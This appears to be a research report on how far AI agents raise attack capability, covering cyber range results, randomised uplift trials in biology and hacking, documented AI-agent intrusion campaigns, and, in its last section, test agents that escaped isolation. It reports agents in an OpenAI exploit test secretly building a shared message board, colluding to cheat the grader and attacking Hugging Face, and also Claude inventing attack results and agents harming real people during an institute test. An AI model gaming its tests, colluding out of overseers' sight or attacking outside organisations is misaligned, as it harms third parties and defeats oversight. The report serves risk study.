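| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
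| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Someone who can run several copies doesn't need a model that succeeds every time. If attempts at The Last Ones are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, five attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. If each has a 60% chance, three attempts raise that to 94%. The copies don't have to coordinate, and it is obvious which of them has taken over the network.

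But this calculation applies better to the range than to a real company's network. The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalise an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. In a defended network, a failed first attempt could alert the defenders and ruin the next four. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

### What a larger token budget adds

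Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached 100 million tokens, and the institute expects that it would have gone further with more. Higher token limits help recent models most. The institute saw the same effect on shorter security tasks, where it normally stops an agent at 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under that limit, and always solved all six without it.

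A single agent can evidently get further in a long attack when it has a much larger budget, so measuring what a team of agents adds would require giving both the same budget.

The budgets are also affordable. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so an OC1 amateur's $1,000 budget would cover 11 runs. The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in these tests, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

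Across its tests, the institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months in 2025. It cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### A network with no planted weakness

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route that its designers left for the agent to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a more secure network, which the models compromised through weaknesses that nobody had planted. The institute built the range with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that building it took five months. The institute had expected it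 to remain unsolved for much longer than it did.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this cyber range is probably above 78%, the lower limit at 95% confidence. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 a run, RAND's budget for an OC1 amateur would pay for five runs, and its budget for an OC2 professional would pay for nearly 60.

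But these runs are not available to just anyone, because the institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, and offers the version with fewer refusals only to approved security users. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, one of similar ability would appear between about March and June 2027, and its developer could not enforce such limits.

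The test was also easier than an attack on a well-defended company in several respects. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It had no cloud systems or real users, although Thesis9 points out that a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in. The institute gave the agents more access at the start than it had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. Their goal was to gain control of one part of the network. Stealing from a company or disabling its equipment would take further steps, so the test can't show how much damage such an attack would do.

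A model that completes every run in one hardened network can still fail most hard problems of a different kind. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, in which a model has to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

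### Single agents and coordinated copies

The institute ran one model repeatedly and does not appear to have tested coordinated copies in these ranges. It uses a simple harness for its shorter tasks to keep results comparable across models, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Zorz reports a similar caveat for Zero Energy. A better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results. The institute also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

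Other researchers have tested multi-agent systems on security exercises. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) compares five open-source systems, some with one agent and some with several, and runs each with four models to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the system around it. The systems also differ in their tools, knowledge sources and planning methods, so the number of agents is not the only difference between them. Anthropic's comparison of agents searching for software flaws included a coordinating swarm but did not cover a whole attack.

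One agent already succeeds every time in Zero Energy, so tests there can't show whether coordination makes new attacks possible. To find out, the institute would need a range that a single agent usually fails even with a large budget.

### How a randomised trial measures uplift

A test of AI alone can't show what a person would achieve with it. The person may ask the wrong questions, believe a wrong answer or reject a right one. In a randomised uplift trial, researchers recruit similar people and randomly assign them to a group with AI or a group without it. Both groups get the same tasks and the same amount of time, and the group without AI can usually still search the internet. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large enough difference between their results is probably due to the AI.

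In the notation used earlier, these trials measure P₀ in the group without AI and P₁ in the group with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word "uplift" because it treats improvement as the expected result. AI can also mislead people or waste their time, and in the largest laboratory trial the group with AI did slightly worse on the main outcome.

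### Novices in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran that trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. The tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught the participants how to do them. The participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 had access to leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content.

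The main outcome was completing all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit, but it can't rule out that AI more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three-quarters.

The trial was inconclusive because the work was much harder than its designers expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

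Other measures were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, the central task with the highest success rate, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps recorded across four of the tasks, the share of participants who reached the step was larger in the AI group. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Overall, AI probably gave a modest benefit, mostly in getting started and making progress.

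### Novices at a computer

Results were very different when participants did the whole task on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices difficult questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific or technical background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 with technical backgrounds were each randomly assigned to work either with or without AI, usually for a single task.

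Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, but this figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts, who had no AI and less time, scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

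AI working alone often did even better than novices using AI. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices who could use several models scored 25.3%. The novices evidently didn't get everything they could from the models, so a better model or harness may not improve their results as much as it improves the model's own. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, people using AI did better than the best model alone, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1%.

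The study's design limits what we can conclude from this gain. A few participants found some of the questions online, and participants inevitably knew whether they had AI. Ten people answered most of the written questions, and they are a small sample of novices no matter how many questions each of them answered.

### Why the gains did not carry over

Both studies used the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models can't explain why their results differ. The studies had different participants, tasks and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, Hong and colleagues' records suggest several reasons why the gain was large for answers but small in the laboratory.

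A benchmark requires only a correct answer, but in a laboratory a person also has to carry it out by hand, keep samples clean and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how an action should look. More copies of a text-based model would not have provided that visual guidance.

Novices also had trouble recognising bad advice. In one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI sent in their first requests sooner, but they were about as likely to ask for the right materials as those without it. An expert would have caught some of these errors. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were right only about 45% of the time even when they were completely confident in their answers.

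Some participants may not have known how to use the models well. Forty per cent of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded a picture, although the models could read them. But participants who used more tokens were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which they had to do by hand. On the ranges, where agents could act and see the results themselves, larger budgets steadily improved performance. The laboratory trial could have missed a similar benefit, because participants chose how much to use the models and those in difficulty may have used them more.

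One of Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks also showed no gain from AI. Both groups received the scientific paper that the task was based on, and the group without AI scored 58.2%, compared with 53.4% for the group with AI. We would expect this result if much of the AI's value elsewhere came from finding the right knowledge, because here both groups already had it. The evidence is only suggestive, because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

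Neither study shows that a novice could make a dangerous virus. The laboratory participants had the equipment and materials ready, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for newer models, or for models with better software around them.

### Trials in cybersecurity

The main trial of AI help with cyberattacks found a much smaller effect than tests with biology questions did, even though a cyberattack also takes place on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes this randomised trial, which RAND ran for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, and half of them had AI. They attempted three complete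 attack exercises of differing difficulty.

The groups generally showed no statistically significant difference in how often they completed a whole exercise. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished an exercise were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this result could also be due to chance. AI helped most clearly at the beginning, as it had in the laboratory. Safeguards also hindered participants, since half of those with AI had requests refused.

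| Trial | People | Main result with AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology (Hong and colleagues) | 153 | 5.2% completed the central tasks, against 6.6% without AI | ratio of 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Biology on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 | accuracy of about 17%, against 5% | odds ratio of 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Cyberattack exercises (Aguirre and colleagues) | 157 | novices' completion of the easiest exercise up 18 points | results generally not significant |

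The cybersecurity result is probably the most out of date. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and in 2025 no publicly released model could complete The Last Ones alone. A novice with a model that takes over a hardened network by itself no longer needs to learn each step. The novice would still have to choose a target, get in and find a model that will cooperate, and none of the three trials tested these tasks together. No comparable trial with models from late 2026 appears to have been published.

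Two smaller studies looked at people in security competitions. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that novices gave the AI poor instructions, which led to errors and failed tasks, while experts gave it richer technical detail. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice who used an agent framework, and concluded that the framework made such competitions easier to enter. This study was not a randomised trial, so it can't establish how the novice would have done with other tools.

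### The trial that would measure the harness

None of these trials with people compared one agent with many. Participants in both biology studies could consult several models, but they had to compare the answers themselves, and no group was limited to a single copy. About half of Zhang and colleagues' participants who had AI access expressed uncertainty when comparing the models' answers. The study of security competitions varied the harness, testing four agent frameworks with three models, but only when the AI worked alone. As far as the published evidence goes, nobody has directly measured actor uplift from a multi-copy harness.

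*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the comparison. The missing trial would estimate how a multi-copy harness changes the number of safe stand-in tasks that novices and small teams complete, compared with a single agent on the same token budget. It would need at least four groups, all using the same model.

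| Group | AI system | Tokens per task, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | none | none |
| One agent, small budget | one copy | 10 million |
| One agent, large budget | one copy | 100 million |
| Many agents | ten coordinated copies | 100 million in total |

Comparing the first two groups would show what a single agent adds to earlier tools. Comparing single agents on small and large budgets would show what the extra tokens add, and comparing the single agent on the large budget with the ten copies would isolate the effect of coordination. A group with ten independent copies could show whether coordination works better than repeated tries. At the prices the AI Security Institute reports, 100 million tokens cost about as much as a few hours of a participant's time, so the AI would not be the main expense.

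The tasks should include parallel and chained goals. For a parallel goal, participants could look for planted mistakes in a hundred small, unrelated programs. For a chained goal, they could restore a broken simulated network in which each repair depends on the previous one. Half the participants could have an automatic checker, while the rest would have to judge the results themselves. If the theory is right, extra copies will help novices much more when they have a checker, so researchers should count how often people accept a wrong result. They should also run the AI without a person to see whether people improve or worsen its performance.

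The trial should include both novices and experienced professionals, with some of each working alone and some in teams of three. Without comparing novices with professionals, researchers could not tell whether a harness replaces expertise or mainly helps people who already have it.

Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

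7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

participants. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 80 people in each group. A harness might add less than that to what a single agent already provides, and detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 385. For teams of three, the formula counts teams, so each group would need more than 1,100 people.

Researchers could reduce these numbers by scoring each step, as the ranges do, and by having each participant use both one agent and many, on different tasks and in random order. Hong and colleagues' trial lost most of its statistical power because so few people finished, so researchers should also try the tasks on a few novices first.

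*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial of a laboratory protocol with volunteers and concludes that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, and should not aim for statistical power. A detailed description would be the better way to learn why a novice ignored a correct warning from one of ten copies. It could not show whether ten copies did better than one with the same number of tokens, because that requires a comparison between groups.

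The agents would also need close supervision. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. The institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and starting to monitor runs in real time (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A trial that gave hundreds of participants ten copies each would have thousands of agents to watch, so it should run on a closed network.

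## Recorded attacks by individuals, gangs and states

The trials used safe stand-ins for real targets, so they can't show what attackers achieve against companies and governments that can respond. Since late 2025, AI developers, security companies and journalists have described more than a dozen campaigns in which criminals or state groups used AI agents, sometimes hundreds at once.

### A state campaign in which AI did most of the work

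In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a professional, well-resourced operation against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

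The group had built its own harness, in which copies of Claude acted as orchestrator and subagents. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved a few key steps, such as breaking in and taking data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At its busiest, the system made several requests per second, which no human team could have done by hand.

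But Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They were well placed to do so because they were experienced and could tell that a password was false as soon as they tried it.

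Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially run attacks of this size. But a skilled team ran this campaign, so it is weak evidence for that conclusion. Later cases are better evidence of what beginners can do.

### A beginner's 14 breaches

One such case, from June 2026, came to light because the attacker ran AI agents on someone else's server. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's entire working folder and gave it to researchers at OALABS. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the folder held records of more than 1,000 agent sessions, which documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

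The attacker mostly typed vague requests and left the agents to decide how to carry them out. The researchers thought the agents supplied much of the skill the attacker appeared to lack. The AI may also have cost the attacker very little, because the folder contained several copies of Claude's software stolen from other people.

After each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report estimating the data's value in dollars. The attacker also obtained a list of ways to make money from it. The logs contain no evidence that the attacker earned anything, though sales could have taken place elsewhere. Profiting from a break-in is evidently a separate problem from getting in, and the agents had not solved it.

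The case suggests that AI greatly increased the attacker's ability to break into companies. It is much weaker evidence that coordinating many copies helped, because the thousand sessions were spread over time and a single capable agent, used repeatedly, might account for all 14 breaches.

### One operator and 1,200 websites

The Chinese-speaking hacker of autumn 2026 made much more use of parallel copies. On 25 September, the hacker began using agents to attack shopping websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100, according to Reuters. The instructions on how to proceed were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.

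The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source harness in which every agent on a project posts what it finds to a shared board. *Inside Cairn*, by Snorre (2026), a researcher at the security company NorForge, connects 14 Cairn control panels and more than 1,100 attack projects to this operator. One person was probably behind the campaign, though Snorre sometimes refers to the operator as a group.

Snorre estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens. If p is the share of attempts that succeed and c is the cost of an attempt, each breach costs c/p on average. Here

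p = 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8.3%

c = $5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4.20

c / p ≈ $50.

Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a similar figure of about $5 per project, or roughly $5,500 for 1,100 projects. The operator used Claude Code and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose low prices help explain the low cost per attempt.

At these prices, an attacker can tolerate many failed attempts. If better defences cut the success rate to a tenth, each breach would cost about $500 in tokens, which is still little for access to a company. The computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran thinks costs this low fundamentally change the economics of such attacks (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*).

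The human work involved more than writing short instructions, though. Snorre found signs that the operator had extensively automated feeding tasks to the agents. One typical task came with a list of real shopping sites, already selected by number of visitors. Somebody had to set up that system, perhaps with help from AI, before the agents could run unattended.

The damage is also unclear. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took, if any. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that they had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said they had entered a separate site that held only product support. The engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating a report about a site run by an outside vendor. Snorre believes the operator wanted lasting access to payment systems to make money later, so the losses may not have occurred yet.

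Only a few victims confirmed a breach to Reuters, and most never replied, so the total of more than 100 comes largely from the operator's own Cairn records. Agents in the espionage campaign had invented successes, and some of the breaches in these records could also be false. If only half were real, each real breach would have cost $100.

### Campaigns with dozens or hundreds of agents

A criminal who used hundreds of agents broke into more organisations, and faster. The security company GreyNoise tracked an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, who exploited flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printing. Four days after PaperCut published a warning on 27 August 2026, the attacker started from an empty workspace and broke into a first real target in just under four hours. When the full campaign began the next morning, the agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

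By the end, the attackers had broken into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. GreyNoise also recorded how far they got after breaking in.

| Stage reached | Number | Share of break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the server | 440 | 100% |
| Took login details | 280 | 64% |
| Took deeper system secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Gained full control of the organisation's network | 12 | 3% |

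The last figure doesn't measure ability alone, because the attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in. The attacker may have meant to return later or to sell the access, and GreyNoise could not tell which. Where the agents gained full control, they took between 5 and 144 minutes to do so.

The number of agents an attacker uses is a poor guide to the damage. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three attackers whose servers the security firm TrendAI examined. One divided the work among 44 specialised agents. In a short period in October 2026, these agents directed "validation activity" at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, though that phrase does not establish that they broke into any of them.

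In the second case, a person led the attack, using AI to plan it and to build tools, and stole land and business records, passwords and email over 24 days. The third attacker, an experienced operator who used AI only to develop tools and scripts, ran an estimated six or more campaigns in ten months. TrendAI concluded that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", although AI has given attackers a larger workforce.

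In September 2026 the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented a spree in which criminals used AI agents to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 payment card records, an average of at least 24,000 per company, Reuters reported. Losses on 600,000 cards would have to average about $1,670 per card to reach $1 billion, and that total would still be spread across 25 separate incidents.

Agents can also prepare an attack that a person carries out. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), about a dozen coordinated agents wrote and tested malicious software for one operator in May 2026, and the operator later used it to deploy ransomware and steal data. Like the lawful software projects that many copies had completed quickly, this was a programming job in which each agent could test its own results.

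### How much skill still matters

Anthropic and Cisco Talos, the research arm of a network equipment company, disagree about whether an attacker still needs skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they orchestrated AI rather than for their technical skill.

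Its strongest example is a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. This one person used subagents and stolen access to AI to track 42 targets and break into at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records on people from a political campaign platform, some of which listed their political opinions. The hacktivist then used stolen data to build a search engine where people linked to a political movement could be looked up by name. Anthropic believes that a year earlier such a campaign would have required many skilled operators.

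Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. It regularly used a lead agent to assign work to many subagents. The group broke into an education company and a retailer, and obtained citizens' records from a government agency. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* makes the strongest claim about what small groups can do with AI. But one of the students had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, so the group's attacks aren't evidence of what complete beginners could do.

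Cisco Talos studied logs and files that attackers had left behind and found that the attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved. Beginners produced tools that worked, though not well, and couldn't improve them. Experts built far more effective systems. One such system used more than a dozen specialised agents to compromise a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and needed no human action while it ran.

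Some operators achieved much less than they planned. One Turkish speaker wanted a lead copy to direct several others on different servers, but Talos found no evidence that this system worked. Another attacker's target list contained 9,180 hosts, and the recovered files held data from 54 of them, or 0.6%. Agents may not have tried every host on the list, so this figure is less precise than the 8% in the Cairn campaign.

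Anthropic and Talos may be describing different parts of an attack. Agents now help people with little skill get into poorly protected systems. Skill still seems to matter for building a working harness, telling real results from false ones, and turning access into money or intelligence. This would explain why a beginner could breach 14 companies but show no sign of profiting from it.

Attackers may also need less skill as models improve. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who had an agent look for targets and attack them by itself, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* dates the recorded session to May 2026 and reports that there were about 460 targets and that most of the autonomous attempts failed. By October, the Cairn agents were completing break-ins alone, and Snorre,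 who had assumed that agents would need at least some supervision, concluded that they no longer did. The two campaigns had different targets and models, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to progress in AI.

### The most damaging thefts

Anthropic warns against treating an operation's autonomy as a measure of its harm. Autonomy makes an operation cheaper, faster and larger, but a person directed every step in several of the worst compromises in its report.

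In a similar case, a lone hacker used Claude and ChatGPT to take 195 million citizen records from at least nine Mexican public bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records outnumber the people affected. The hacker combined manual work with AI, and Gambit Security, which investigated the theft, found that the AI greatly shortened each stage.

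Some criminals reached many victims through one supplier. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a second such breach, an attacker took data from thousands of customer organisations. AI agents did nearly all the work in one stage of the first operation, which gave the attacker access to more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours.

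None of these cases clearly passes the threshold of $1 billion from a single incident, because nobody has established the losses in dollars. Hackers did pass it in late October 2026, when they stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026).

Preparation for the Binance hack was very different from preparation for a cheap campaign against many websites. Binance's own investigation, as Futurism reported in November, described months of work that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that hijacking the tool was the only new step and that the others needed no AI.

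A state team carried out the one recorded attack that clearly passes the threshold, and it spent months on a single target. There is no evidence that many copies made the attack possible. To match it, the Cairn operator would have had to make $63 million from each of 100 breaches. Another Cairn user that Snorre watched tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange, but Reuters reported only the attempt.

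### Wide campaigns and single targets

The table compares the cases for which investigators have published the most detail.

| Campaign | Operator | Targets | Breached | Work left to people | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | professional state-linked team | about 30 | a handful | 10–20% of the effort | stolen data, value unknown |
| Beginner's break-ins | one low-skilled person | unknown | at least 14 | vague requests | stolen data, no sign of profit |
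| Cairn campaign | probably one person | over 1,200 | over 100 | short instructions, setting up the list of targets | not established |
| PaperCut campaign | unknown number, probably Russian-speaking | about 1,000 addresses on an early list | 440 servers | directing the campaign and choosing when to follow up | stolen login details |
| Hacktivism | one person | 42 | at least 14 | choosing targets, directing agents | stolen political and personal data |
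| 44 agents against Japan | unknown | at least 19 | not established | unknown | not established |
| Binance | North Korean state team, according to the FBI | 1 | 1 | months of preparation | $6.3 billion |

In theory, many copies should help most with parallel goals, and the recorded attacks largely fit this prediction. The longest lists of victims come from campaigns in which any vulnerable target would do. The Cairn operator could fail on more than nine sites out of ten and still breach over 100. An operator who needed to breach one particular company among those targets would have had only about an 8% chance.

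A Russian-speaking criminal described in Anthropic's 2026 report tried similar methods on roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. The attacker wanted to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. Trying many routes didn't help because they all led to the same well-protected target.

The PaperCut figures support the same conclusion, since hundreds of break-ins led to full control of only 12 networks. The evidence would be stronger if the attacker had tried to go further after every break-in.

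However, a break-in is itself a chain of dependent steps, and the agents completed many break-ins. Successful Cairn intrusions typically took around 23 hours. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, searched for other systems connected to it, and got in through one of those after hours of trial and error. Snorre, who has worked in security for almost three decades, was impressed. A chain of this length is no longer a barrier in itself. The operator's advantage was being able to start 1,200 chains and keep whichever succeeded.

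The distinction also blurs when one victim holds the data or money of many others. A wide search for weak targets may reach a supplier with thousands of customers, and a single breach then does as much damage as a whole campaign. A smaller example is the October 2026 attack on OpenCode, a programming tool. Forlini reports that the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, up to $1,700 in some cases. Among the recorded campaigns, breaches of shared suppliers come closest to turning a parallel goal into one large incident.

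### Which attackers investigators see

Most of these cases became public because the attacker made a mistake. The Cairn operator left control panels open to the internet. The beginner ran the agents on a stranger's server, and once asked Claude to edit a CV containing the attacker's full name. Talos worked from files that other attackers had failed to protect. Snorre found no obvious state activity on the open panels, but noted that state hackers presumably know how to secure theirs.

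Careful attackers are therefore missing from much of the record, and they may be more capable than the ones we know about. Other kinds of selection exaggerate the danger. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and cautions that they aren't typical misuse. The Cairn operator was the most prolific of the hackers Snorre observed. Investigators are also more likely to write about a campaign with 100 victims than one that achieved nothing. These biases work in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

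Several of the investigators also sell protection against such attacks, and Anthropic sells models that it promotes for defence. Many of the cases come from very few sources. Gambit Security investigated both the Mexican theft and the 25-company card thefts. It also documented the attacks on seven companies reported in eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) and a suspected ransomware operator's intrusions at six organisations, reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*.

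Some findings have outside support. Reuters independently identified the Cairn victims and contacted them. SC Media reports that a second security firm, Blackpoint, separately observed the PaperCut campaign. Unlike most reports that begin with the victims, the Cairn panels can provide a success rate, because they listed failed projects as well as successful ones.

### What the extra copies added

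No recorded case shows what the same operator would have achieved with one agent, or with none. Anthropic points out that criminals were scanning the internet for vulnerable systems before they had AI. Once an attacker has a working exploit for a common program, an ordinary script can use it against hundreds of servers. In the PaperCut campaign, the agents may have helped mainly by finding and testing the exploit within four hours, which perhaps took only a few copies.

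Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects coordination to help more in real attacks than in Anthropic's search for software flaws, where a swarm and independent agents had similar yields per token. A group of agents can do more before defenders respond, and one agent can use another's discovery to decide what to look for. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing a coordinated attack with a similar uncoordinated one, and no such uncoordinated attack has been recorded.

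The Cairn campaign allows a rough estimate of how much running projects in parallel added. It had lasted about three weeks, or 504 hours, when Reuters described it. If every attempt had taken 23 hours and the operator had run one project at a time, the agents could have tried about 22 sites and would have breached about two. If the failed attempts had taken five hours each, the agents could have tried about 78 sites and breached six or seven. Running many projects at once therefore multiplied the number of breaches by between 15 and 55.

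That gain came from running the projects in parallel, and it didn't require them to communicate. Parallel work also made the campaign faster for about the same token cost as running the projects one after another over months or years. Slower attacks would have given website owners more time to fix their sites' weaknesses and investigators more time to notice. The agents in this campaign had reached more than 100 companies by the time the first report about it appeared.

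## Swarms that formed without permission, and whether copies stay on task

In the recorded attacks, a person started the agents and gave them a harmful goal. In the summer of 2026, agents that were only taking tests formed swarms on their own and attacked organisations nobody had told them to attack. These cases show how far a swarm can get without human direction, and how hard it might be for a criminal to keep one on task.

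### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must exploit the flaw to retrieve hidden text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents should have had no internet access and no contact with each other. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

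Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck on those 198 looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave notes for each other on an internal service, and turned it into a message board. Other agents had been doing the same since May. OpenAI had unknowingly deleted their board while repairing an outage caused by the agents' heavy use, but new agents had set up another by 8 July.

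In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the program marking the test would also check how they had obtained it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the marking worked.

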